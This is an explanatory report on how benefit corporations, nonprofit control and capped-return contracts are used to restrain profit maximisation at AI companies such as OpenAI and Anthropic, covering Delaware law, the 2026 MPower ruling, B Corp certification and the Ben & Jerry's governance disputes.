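# Benefit corporations, nonprofit control and investment contracts as alternatives to profit maximisation in AI companies

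## Why an AI company might not want to maximise profit, and three ways to arrange it

Founders can use benefit corporations, nonprofit control and investment contracts to keep investors' returns from overriding a company's public purpose. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. By October 2025 that arm had become a benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns, the interests of those the company affects and a stated public benefit. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, combines a benefit corporation with a trust that elects directors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that the founders of both companies doubted that the profit motive would keep the dangers of their own products in check.

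### How a company is governed

A company raises money by selling shares, which usually give their holders both economic rights and voting rights. Economic rights are a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if someone buys the company. Voting rights are a say in who sits on the board of directors and in a few large decisions, such as a merger. A share can carry either kind of right without the other. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has public shares with one vote each and insiders' shares with ten. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, held 13.6% of the equity and still had majority control, as the judge noted in the Delaware case *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024).

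Delaware comes up often in this subject because companies can choose the state whose law governs their internal affairs, and OpenAI and Anthropic both chose Delaware. So have 68.2% of the Fortune 500, according to Engadget's *Why OpenAI is trying to untangle its 'bespoke' corporate structure*.

The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* gives directors, not shareholders, the power to manage a company's business, unless its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. The directors hire and dismiss the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers). Holders of a majority of the voting shares can ordinarily remove any director, with or without a reason.

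The certificate of incorporation, which founders file with the state, sets the company's purpose, share classes and voting rules. Most certificates allow any lawful business, but founders may specify a narrower purpose. They may also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, whom only that class can then remove without cause. A founder can therefore sell most of the economic rights in a company and still let someone other than the buyers choose its board. Anthropic's trust gets its power from a special class of shares like this.

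Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty and care in the decisions they make for it. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put their own interests first or to break the law for profit, however large. According to *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's guide to its corporate law, the duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the state's courts step in only for gross negligence, which is a drastic departure from what a careful director would do.

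### Shareholder primacy and the freedom directors already have

Under Delaware's standard formula, directors owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The formula does not include workers, customers or neighbours. It fits with shareholder primacy, an influential view in US corporate law and practice that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit.

The legal scholar Ann Lipton sets out the usual argument for shareholder primacy. Lenders, staff and suppliers have contracts that fix what they receive. Shareholders take whatever is left, so they would hesitate to invest without some assurance that directors will pursue their interests. Lipton (2025) also describes shareholder primacy as largely a compromise to keep politics out of business management. A board with a single financial goal does not have to take sides over what is good for society.

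How far the law requires companies to maximise profit is disputed. Rhee (2018) found that the idea of profit maximisation was widely accepted but its legal status was still uncertain. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in articles that Laster quotes that directors must treat shareholders' welfare as their sole end and may look after other people only as a means to it.

In practice, the business judgment rule gives directors more room than that suggests. Under this presumption, a court will not second-guess a board's decision, even one that turned out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith. A board can therefore pay for more safety testing or hold back a product, and defend the choice as good for the company in the long run. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of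 Externalities* (2024) explains that the law does not compel directors to reduce the lawful harm their company does to outsiders, but leaves them free to do so as long as shareholders go along with it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* starts from a model by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales of a company with many small shareholders. In the model, a bidder offers a premium for the shares, planning to raise profits by dropping a costly ethical commitment. Even shareholders who dislike the plan sell, because each knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who see this coming drop the commitment themselves before any bidder appears, a process Hart and Zingales named "amoral drift". They argue that the main threat to a conscientious board is the market for its shares, and that directors make things worse when they mistakenly believe the law requires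 them to maximise profit.

### What makes a nonprofit different

A nonprofit may earn money, but it may not distribute profit to owners. It has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its purposes. Its assets must also stay with those purposes. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that a nonprofit can change its purpose if the original one has become defunct, but cannot simply give up its assets for other ends.

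A nonprofit has no shareholders to hold its directors to their duty, so that job falls to the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. Usually only the attorney general and the directors themselves have standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim to court. Some states may let donors sue, but Delaware does not. This protects a nonprofit board very well from people who want money out of the organisation, but also from people who think the board is doing a poor job, unless a busy attorney general takes up their complaint.

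A nonprofit may own or control an ordinary company, and OpenAI has relied on this since 2019.

### The case for a special structure in AI

Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it a negative externality. Laster gives the example of a factory that can choose between a cheap, dirty process and a more expensive, cleaner one. The owners keep all the extra profit from the dirty process but suffer only a little of the pollution, which spreads over the whole neighbourhood. Kolt (2024) applies the same reasoning to AI, arguing that the organisations that build these systems do not bear the costs of diffuse harm to society and so have limited incentive to install adequate safeguards.

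An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a company worth $500bn could release a new model a year early. The early release would earn its investors $10bn, but it would also carry a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys the company and costs outsiders $5tn.

| Invented figures, in expectation | Investors | Outsiders | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing a year early | +$10bn | 0 | +$10bn |
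| 1% chance of losing the $500bn company | −$5bn | 0 | −$5bn |
| 1% chance of $5tn in harm | 0 | −$50bn | −$50bn |
| Result | +$5bn | −$50bn | −$45bn |

Investors should want the release, and everyone together should want the delay. Nobody in the example is reckless or misinformed. The investors have counted the disaster, but only the part of it that lands on them. They would accept any risk below 2%, the point at which the expected loss of the company equals the $10bn gain. For everyone together the limit is about 0.18%. At any risk between those two figures, a board that serves only its shareholders will release a model that does more harm than good on average. (The table leaves out what customers gain from having the model sooner. That gain would have to exceed $45bn to reverse the result.)

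The investors in the table own nothing but this company. Someone with shares across the whole economy would also bear part of the $5tn, and might prefer to wait. The plaintiff in the Meta case used this reasoning to argue that Meta's directors should have to avoid profits that damage the wider economy, because most of its public shareholders hold diversified portfolios. Laster dismissed the claim in April 2024. He held that directors serve shareholders as investors in that one company, though founders who want a different duty can write it into the certificate.

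If the company in the example were a pure nonprofit, it would have no investors pressing for early release, but it wouldn't have their money either. OpenAI began on donations, found that it needed more capital for its research, and set up subsidiaries that could sell equity. Microsoft invested $10bn within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In December 2024 OpenAI wrote that it needed to raise "more capital than we'd imagined", in a post that Engadget quotes. The special structures are meant to let companies raise money on that scale without giving investors the final say over decisions.

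### The case against

A company that doesn't maximise profit must still give someone the final say, and critics doubt that this person will use it well. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call such people "self-appointed mission guardians". Guardians may do too little, because they have no financial reason to pursue the mission and because founders, investors and employees with shares all press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter's own worry is that guardians may also do too much. Since guardians don't answer to investors, they may act in ways that harm or endanger investors and also set back the mission. Fried and Reiter think this has already happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and at OpenAI.

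*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is also pessimistic, but for a different reason. It argues that AI companies weakened the wrong group when they limited shareholders' power. Scarce engineers who hold equity and suppliers of computing power who have a claim on profits want models released early as much as shareholders do, and a company cannot train models without them.

Vague goals are another problem. The mission of OpenAI's benefit corporation, CNA reported, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.) Jens Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Engadget that a company with so broad a purpose "can always defend every decision". In the invented example, the chance of disaster is known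 to be 1%, but in real life nobody knows the figure. A board that wants to release could put it at 0.1%, at which the release benefits everyone on balance, and a promise to benefit humanity gives no reason to prefer one estimate to the other.

In the Meta case, Laster took the view that regulation is better suited to the problem, writing that to ask state corporate law to deal with externalities is "to pick the wrong tool for the job". Delaware is one small state among fifty, and a company that disliked strict rules there could move. A voluntary structure is weaker still, since it binds only the company that adopts it, and a competitor without one can release its own model early. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), accepts that good corporate governance can help during a transition, but thinks that only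 governments can manage catastrophic risk in the long run.

Much of this is persuasive, but it depends on the regulation existing. One option is liability. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) proposes at first holding companies strictly liable for harm that their AI causes, so that victims need not prove carelessness. In the example, a lawsuit would not change the investors' calculation, because the disaster has already destroyed the $500bn company and left nothing to pay the $5tn. Strine recognises this problem and proposes that liability pass up the chain of ownership until it reaches individual investors, which would be a large departure from how companies now work.

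Rules that apply before release would avoid the difficulty. *The Case for AI Regulation*, an opinion essay in Persuasion, proposes mandatory testing by independent evaluators. It also shows that such rules are contested. 27 states enacted 73 AI laws in 2025, and in December of that year President Trump issued an executive order against "excessive state regulation". Strine complains that corporate political spending weakens the regulation he wants, and Laster notes that Strine has called for wider use of benefit corporations since leaving the bench. Hart and Zingales argue more generally that no government can regulate every harm perfectly, and that some harms are cheaper to avoid than to clean up. This evidence suggests that a company's structure is most useful where no law yet applies, though it is a poor reason not to regulate.

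### Three tools

Founders have three main ways to change the outcome in the example, and OpenAI and Anthropic have combined them.

The first way is to change the directors' duty by forming a benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company chose this form because it gives the board legal latitude to weigh the effects on outsiders when deciding, for instance, whether to deploy a system. In the case of the early release, the duty would require directors to weigh the outsiders' expected loss of $50bn against the investors' expected gain of $5bn. They could choose delay without breaching that duty, although investors might still vote them out.

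Founders can also give a nonprofit or a trust the power to appoint the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), describes a body of experts whose power grows until it can elect a majority of the board. Directors who delayed the release could then keep their seats, because the people who choose them would have no share in the lost $10bn.

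The last tool is a contract that changes the payoff by capping what investors can receive and sending the rest elsewhere. Investors who had already reached the cap would gain nothing from the extra $10bn but would still have a 1% chance of losing what the company owed them, so they too would have reason to wait.

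## Delaware's benefit corporation law and its first court test, the MPower case

OpenAI and Anthropic are both benefit corporations, a legal form that Delaware added to its corporation law in 2013. A benefit corporation is in most respects an ordinary company, but the law changes what its certificate of incorporation must contain, what its directors must weigh, and who can sue them over it. For thirteen years directors had almost no rulings to guide them, and CNA reports that the online marketplace Etsy cited legal uncertainty as one reason for not converting in 2017. The first ruling on the duties of benefit corporation directors came in July 2026, in a dispute over the rescue of MPower, a student-loan company.

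### What the statute requires

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a benefit corporation's certificate of incorporation to identify at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be any positive effect, or reduction in a negative effect, on people, communities or interests other than the shareholders. It may be scientific, educational, religious, environmental or of another kind, and no state official judges whether it is worthwhile. For example, the eyewear maker Warby Parker promotes access to vision care, and Anthropic's stated benefit is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of ...".

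Section 365(a) requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated public benefit. The statute doesn't assign weights to these interests, so a board can meet the duty whether it gives profit most of the weight or much less. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026) observe in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* that practitioners therefore see the form as giving managers flexibility, without guaranteeing that the company will be run any differently from an ordinary one. Founders who want a fixed priority have to write it into the certificate of incorporation, as OpenAI did by requiring its board to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

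Section 365(b) protects directors who make these trade-offs. It treats them as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if their decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" (disinterested directors have no personal stake that conflicts with the company's interests). The Delaware lawyers Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, describe this safe harbour as a business judgment rule in statutory form. But it also lets a board admit that its decision will leave shareholders worse off, whereas an ordinary board has to defend spending on outsiders as good for shareholders in the long run.

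The statute is also lenient about conflicts of interest. Owning shares in the company does not by itself make a director conflicted, so in the invented example of the early release, a director who stood to gain from the extra $10bn could vote for it and keep the protection. Under Section 365(c), even if a board fails to balance at all, the failure does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules that let a company spare its directors from damages or cover their legal costs, unless the directors have a conflict of interest. Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, conclude that a board can ignore the duty with little risk of financial liability. Founders who want the duty to have more force can opt out of this rule in the certificate.

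At least once every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement sets out the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore sets the standards and also judges whether the company has met them. Delaware does not require the company to have the statement audited or to publish it. A company can choose to have its certificate or bylaws require more frequent statements, publication or certification by an outside body.

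Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2m if that is less. Chen and Mezzanotti give OpenAI's valuation in June 2026 as $840bn. A 2% stake was then worth $16.8bn, whereas $2m worth of shares would be enough if the company were listed.

### Adopting the status and giving it up

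Founders can choose benefit corporation status when they incorporate, as Anthropic's did in 2021. An existing company has to amend its certificate, which was difficult until 2020. The Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019) required the approval of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock to adopt or drop the status. The Delaware General Assembly's 2013 act also gave appraisal rights to shareholders who opposed becoming a benefit corporation, so they could ask a court to value their shares and make the company buy them out.

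In 2020 the legislature deleted these special rules. A company now becomes a benefit corporation, or stops being one, through the ordinary procedure for amending its certificate: the board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it. Section 363, which used to contain the voting rules, now only prohibits mergers between a nonprofit without shareholders and a benefit corporation. That prohibition matters to a group like OpenAI's, which includes both kinds of entity.

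The amendment made benefit corporation status easier to adopt and easier to drop. The law professors Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask what value the statute still has when shareholders can abandon the status more freely, and whether its benefits can last in a listed company. Their doubt applies to any AI company that relies on the status alone. If investors with 60% of the votes dislike a costly safety decision, they can replace the directors, have the new board propose an amendment, and vote to turn the company back into an ordinary corporation. To lock in its mission, a company needs another provision in its certificate, such as a higher voting threshold or a class of shares whose holders must consent to the change.

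Many founders have not gone that far. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, studied the listed companies that use the form and found weak commitments in some of their certificates. Companies whose law firms had more relevant experience were more likely to have stronger provisions, so he suspects that inexperience explains part of the weakness. He advises regulators to wait while practice matures. That advice is reasonable for shoe and insurance companies, but less comforting when the certificate is supposed to restrain a company whose products could do serious harm before then.

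### The rescue of MPower

MPower Financing, a Delaware benefit corporation, lends to international students who want to attend university in the United States and has issued more than $600m in loans. In October 2024 it hired an investment bank to raise up to $100m by selling shares at more than $20 each, but the attempt failed. MPower's agreements with its lenders required it to hold at least $17m in cash by 31 January 2025. The account of what happened next comes from Cook (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* The judge took the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, as a judge must when deciding whether to dismiss a case before trial.

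Two investment firms, Tilden Park and King Street, had lent MPower nearly $109m and owned 25.5% of its common stock. Tilden Park had also chosen two of MPower's directors. On 20 January the firms offered $15m. On 30 January, a day before the deadline, they raised the offer to $20m and added the right to convert MPower's existing debt to them into shares at $2.04 each, a price that later rose to $2.25. In 2021 investors had valued the shares at $15.50. Full conversion would raise the two firms' stake to nearly 85% and cut everyone else's from 74.5% to about 15%.

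The board accepted the terms but kept the right to look for a better offer. In February it gave the decision to a committee of three directors with no stake in the deal. The committee hired its own lawyers and a financial adviser, Gordian Capital, and told Gordian to find the same amount of money with much less dilution. The committee opened the company's records to possible bidders on 6 March and gave them until 15 March to make offers. When a group of existing shareholders offered to raise $20m, Gordian turned them away.

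Shareholders with more than half of the stock wrote to the board to object and ask for a vote. MPower's chief executive and one of its lawyers had also recommended a vote. The committee approved the deal on 28 March without holding one. Under the final agreement, the firms lent about $28m and gained the right to appoint seven directors and to veto new shares, new debt, mergers, and the hiring and firing of managers.

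Shareholders who owned nearly 30% of the company sued the committee members for breach of fiduciary duty and the two firms for aiding and abetting it. They objected mainly to the dilution. They argued that directors who sell control of a company must get the best price reasonably available, and that this committee had not tried hard enough, since its adviser had not approached large student lenders such as Sallie Mae.

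### Why the duty to get the best price does not apply

The duty they relied on comes from a 1986 Delaware Supreme Court decision about the cosmetics company Revlon. Directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best value reasonably available for the shareholders. They may not accept a lower bid even if the bidder would treat the staff better. Courts also examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions, a practice known as enhanced scrutiny, because even honest directors may have private reasons to prefer one buyer.

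Delaware judges had often confused the standard of conduct, which concerns what directors must do, with the standard of review, which concerns how closely a court examines what they did. Cook separated the two and held that the Revlon duty to maximise the price, as a standard of conduct, does not bind the directors of a benefit corporation, because section 365(a) requires them to weigh the price against two other interests. Strine had reached the same view in a 2014 article that Cook quotes. Other lawyers had thought that a court might still ask whether the board had taken reasonable steps to maximise the total value, leaving it free only to decide how to divide that value between shareholders and the public.

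The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the result a "sweet pill", after the "poison pill" that boards use to fend off hostile bids. The directors of a benefit corporation can turn down the highest bidder without breaching their duty if that bidder would not support the mission. This partly addresses the problem of amoral drift, in which directors drop a costly commitment because they fear a bidder who would drop it anyway. Directors have no comparable protection from their own shareholders, who can elect a board that will accept the bid.

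### Why the shareholders lost

Cook dismissed the case under the safe harbour in section 365(b). The plaintiffs had to allege facts that would take the committee outside it, but they conceded that the three directors were disinterested. They also conceded that they had no facts to show gross negligence, the usual test of whether directors informed themselves properly.

Cook then applied a stricter test, which asks whether the directors' efforts to inform themselves were unreasonable, and the complaint failed that too. Directors of a benefit corporation must inform themselves about three interests, so a plaintiff who calls them uninformed has to address all three. This complaint addressed only the price. According to Morrison Foerster, it used the words "public benefit" once, to describe what type of company MPower was.

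The plaintiffs later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all. Cook rejected the argument because they first raised it in a brief, when it was too late to add to their complaint, and offered no facts to support it. They could have used their right as shareholders to inspect the company's records but had not.

The committee easily met the last condition of the safe harbour. Cook read "ordinary, sound judgment" as the old test of corporate waste, under which a deal is wasteful only if the company gets essentially nothing in return. MPower had received the cash it needed. Dorff and colleagues quote a 1995 Delaware opinion that likened a wasteful deal by careful, disinterested directors to the Loch Ness monster, as something that possibly does not exist.

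The court also dismissed the claim against the two investment firms. Section 365(b) deems protected directors to have satisfied their duties, so there was no breach for the firms to assist. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* points out that under Delaware's other safe harbours, a buyer may still be liable even when the directors are protected.

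The outcome is strange for a law meant to protect missions. The directors won because their duty extended beyond price, yet nobody showed the court that they had considered international students at all. The deal also gave two investment firms 85% of the votes once they converted their debt, enough to end MPower's benefit corporation status by themselves, even under the old two-thirds requirement.

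### What the court left open

Cook reasoned that a sale of control has large consequences whatever the company's legal form, so a court might still review a benefit corporation's sale more closely. Under this test, which he called "PBC" enhanced scrutiny, the court would ask whether the directors' balancing of the three interests fell outside the range of reasonableness. He did not decide whether the test applies, because the safe harbour already resolved the case, but he added that the committee would almost certainly have passed it.

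He also left open what "informed" means in the safe harbour when control is for sale. If it means only the absence of gross negligence, directors have the same generous protection as in everyday decisions. If it means reasonable effort, courts would review the sale more closely, and a board that sells an AI company would have to show that it had made a reasonable effort to study the effects on the public. Nor did he decide whether directors who never attempted to balance could be guilty of bad faith. Section 365(c) appears to rule this out for directors without a conflict, but the defendants had not raised it and Cook did not rule on it.

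Lawyers already differ over how much the opinion requires of a board. Morrison Foerster thinks Cook's reasoning suggests that a director could defeat a claim of being uninformed by showing that they had considered any one of the three interests. On that reading, a board that had studied only the revenue from a new model could still count as informed. The firm warns against relying on this, and a later court could easily read the passage more narrowly, since these plaintiffs had ignored two of the interests. Greco and Guarnera advise boards to inform themselves about all three and to record in their minutes that they did so.

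The Court of Chancery is a trial court, and Cook could have dismissed the case without reaching his conclusions about Revlon. Morrison Foerster therefore treats those conclusions as an important signal that does not bind future judges.

### A permission that outsiders cannot enforce

The law lets directors sacrifice profit but gives outsiders no way to make them do so. Under section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by an AI model might sue the company for the injury, but could not sue the directors for failing to weigh the danger before release. The statute gives no public official the supervisory role that a state attorney general has over a nonprofit.

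That leaves the shareholders, who usually have the least to gain from enforcing a costly mission. In the early-release example, a shareholder who won a delay in court would lose investors as a group an expected $5bn. Even the Educational Testing Service, an education nonprofit among the MPower plaintiffs, joined a complaint about the price. An employee or a charity with enough stock might care more about the mission than the return, and a modest fund could meet the $2m threshold for suing a listed company, which applies to Anthropic once its shares trade on a national exchange. The plaintiffs would still have to overcome the safe harbour.

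For an AI company, then, the form mainly protects directors. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco read the ruling as giving significant protection and flexibility to a board that is informed, disinterested and has a rational purpose. (Simmerman is one of the lawyers who advised Anthropic on the trust and wrote about it.) A board would have that protection whether it delayed the release in the example or went ahead after considering the same figures.

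### B Corp certification is something else

People often confuse benefit corporations with B Corps. A B Corp is a company that B Lab, a Philadelphia nonprofit, has certified as meeting B Lab's social and environmental standards. The company answers detailed questions about its governance, staff, suppliers and environmental record, B Lab checks the answers, and the company pays an annual fee that rises with its revenue. In 2015 the fee ran from $500 to more than $50,000, according to Murray (2015), in *An Early Report on Benefit Reports*. B Lab also expects a certified company to make a legal commitment to its stakeholders, which for a Delaware corporation generally means becoming a benefit corporation. Benefit corporations do not have to be certified, and most need never deal with B Lab.

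Under the system B Lab used for years, a company needed 80 points out of 200, and a high score in one area could make up for a poor one elsewhere. The standards B Lab published in April 2025 replaced the total with minimum requirements in each of seven areas, including climate, human rights, fair work and government affairs.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a B Corp certification. Certification would give the public little information about the dangers at issue here, because the seven areas it covers do not include the testing of AI models.

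Outside Delaware, most states have followed a model act that requires more of benefit corporations than Delaware law does. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | Delaware benefit corporation | Benefit corporation under the model act | B Corp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants the status | The state, on filing | The state, on filing | B Lab, a private body |
| Reporting | To shareholders, at least every two years | To shareholders and the public, every year | To B Lab, for certification and renewal |
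| Outside standard | Optional | Required | B Lab's own |
| Outside check | None required | None required | B Lab's review |
| Who can act on a failure | Shareholders above a threshold | Mainly shareholders | B Lab, by withdrawing the label |

### Do companies report, and do investors mind?

The model act makes benefit corporations' reports public, so researchers can count them. Murray gathered data by hand on early benefit corporations and found that fewer than 10% had produced the required report. Dorff and colleagues, citing the same data, put the figure at 8%. The companies were new and the count is more than ten years old, so the rate may have improved. Murray blamed vague requirements and the lack of effective enforcement. Both problems exist in Delaware, where the statute sets no penalty for a missing statement. Outsiders cannot easily repeat his count there, because Delaware companies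 need only send their statements to shareholders. Since most of the companies Murray studied skipped a public report, Delaware companies seem unlikely to take more care over statements that few people will see.

Dorff and colleagues found 295 Delaware benefit corporations that received outside funding between 2013 and 2019, excluding one unusually large listed company. Together they raised more than $2.5bn in 707 funding rounds, and annual investment rose from $139m in 2014 to $871m in 2019. Much of the money came from ordinary profit-seeking venture funds, in rounds slightly smaller than those of comparable companies.

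The authors doubt that the legal form attracted the money. Good start-ups are scarce, and a fund that wants a share in one may tolerate its founders' choice of form. The authors also found more investment in companies that sell to consumers, where a public mission can help sales. This fits the suspicion that companies adopt the form for its image, known as "purpose washing", though the authors consider other explanations. The sample contains only companies that raised money, so it cannot show how many tried and failed.

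Chen and Mezzanotti compared all of the more than 6,000 benefit corporations registered in Delaware up to the end of 2024 with ordinary start-ups. Within three years of founding, 11.2% of the benefit corporations had raised venture capital, against 5.6% of Delaware start-ups generally. The difference remained when they controlled for industry, year and location, and when they left out funds dedicated to social impact. Investments were similar in size in both groups, and the benefit corporations did at least as well when investors sold their stakes.

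They argue that this is partly because some investors want more than money. Funds with stated social aims were more likely to back benefit corporations, and investment fell in states that limited public pension funds' ability to consider such aims. Founders who choose the form may also differ in ways the data do not capture, for example by planning from the start to seek outside capital.

Their most telling result for AI companies is that, among companies that both converted to the form and raised venture capital, nearly 80% converted with or after their first investment, often with it. Venture funds usually hold a veto over such a change, so they must have agreed to it. Investors who give up a legal claim to come first presumably do not expect to lose much by it, and they could take it back with a majority of the votes.

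## Companies outside AI with a protected mission: Ben & Jerry's, Etsy and Novo Nordisk

Founders in other industries have tried to protect their companies' missions by means other than benefit corporation status, and some of these protections have lasted for decades, far longer than any at OpenAI or Anthropic. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's relied on a contract with the company that bought it, the online marketplace Etsy relied on a private certification, and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk relies on a foundation that holds most of the shareholder votes.

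### The contract Ben & Jerry's signed in 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield's company had combined selling ice cream with political campaigning since 1978. In April 2000 its board accepted an offer of $43.60 a share from Unilever, a consumer goods group. Just Food reported that the offer valued the company at $326m. According to *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (2012), it is a "popular legend" that corporate law forced the directors to accept over the founders' objections, but the claim is often repeated in debates over new corporate forms.

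The founders' side obtained unusual terms in the merger contract, which Cohen (2022) put before a court in *Declaration of Ben Cohen*. The contract provides for a board of eleven, with seven independent directors who choose their own successors. An outside firm, Meadowbrook Lane, appoints two members, Unilever appoints one, and the chief executive holds the last seat. Unilever bought every share and could ordinarily have dismissed the whole board, but it promised to elect the people the independent directors designated, and to remove one of them only if a majority of the independent directors asked in writing.

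The contract gives this board "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for the integrity of its brand. A majority can stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark, if it reasonably finds the step inconsistent with the brand. Unilever kept all other powers, including the final say on the annual business plan. It hires, pays and dismisses the chief executive after consulting a two-member committee of the board.

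The company also had to give at least $1.1m a year to charity, adjusted for inflation and sales, and the board could direct the money to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation. After ten years, the duty continued only while the foundation's activities remained "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. The rights in the contract are much narrower. The two people it names can enforce promises about staff benefits, jobs, the company's presence in Vermont and a fund for socially minded suppliers, and directors can enforce the rules on who joins and leaves the board. Only the parties to the contract can enforce the board's powers over the mission and the brand. After the merger, those parties were a Unilever subsidiary and Ben & Jerry's itself, which Unilever owned.

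### The West Bank and Gaza disputes

This gap mattered little for about twenty years. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), which presents the directors' side, the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory and resisted cheaper ingredients. The serious conflict began in 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop doing business in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever responded by selling the brand's rights there to its Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger.

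Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue in July 2022, with Unilever's two appointees voting against. According to Food Dive, a federal judge refused to block the sale, ruling that the harm Ben & Jerry's feared was too speculative. The parties settled that December. Unilever agreed to respect the board's authority and to pay $5m to organisations chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal. Under a later amendment, it also agreed to pay $2m a year for ten years to a group that supports Palestinian almond farmers.

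The episode is the main evidence for Fried and Reiter's worry that mission guardians may do too much. The board made a political decision and Unilever's shareholders bore the consequences, including a lawsuit from investors who said Unilever had misled them about the decision. The counter-argument is that Unilever had agreed to this arrangement and bought the brand partly for its activist reputation.

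In a second lawsuit, filed in November 2024, the directors alleged that Unilever had blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza, stopped a post for Donald Trump's inauguration because it named him, and pushed out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with the board. Unilever denied censoring the company and said that Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). No court has decided between these accounts. Greenfield resigned in September 2025. His letter, quoted in Fortune (2025), lamented the loss of the independence that the merger agreement was supposed to secure "in perpetuity".

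### After the separation from Unilever

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a stake of just under 20%. Within days Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit for Ben & Jerry's directors, which counted years already served, and a new code of conduct that they had to sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever.

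Magnum says that it removed nobody. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that three directors "chose to make themselves ineligible" by refusing to sign the code, and that the nine-year limit applies across the business. The former directors reply that a rule disqualifying a sitting director amounts to removal, which the contract forbids without their consent. The contract gives each side some support, since it requires directors to follow Unilever's code of conduct but does not limit how many one-year terms they may serve.

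Judge Kevin Castel ruled on 21 August 2026, 21 months after the directors sued. He dismissed seven claims and part of an eighth because the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue for the company. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quotes a passage on the board's powers, which "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's". He allowed the former directors' challenge to the new eligibility rules to continue, along with claims for unpaid settlement money. This outcome matches the contract, which gives directors a remedy over who sits on the board but not over what the board may do.

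Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and said it intended to replace its foundation. Cohen said in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) that the company had added the directors improperly. A company spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The existing foundation has had its funding cut since April 2025. *Ben & Jerry's Foundation may suspend operations after funding cut* (Reuters, 2026) reports that an audit backed by Unilever found weak financial controls, a finding the foundation disputes, and that the foundation will suspend operations at the end of 2026 unless a court rules in its favour.

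In a filing of 4 September, Magnum in turn alleged that Mittal fostered a toxic culture, put friends on the board and steered about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers, quoted in News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*, call this character assassination. The claims are unproven, but they concern a weakness of the design. When directors choose their own successors, an owner who suspects them of misconduct has no ordinary way to replace them and a strong reason to look for an indirect one.

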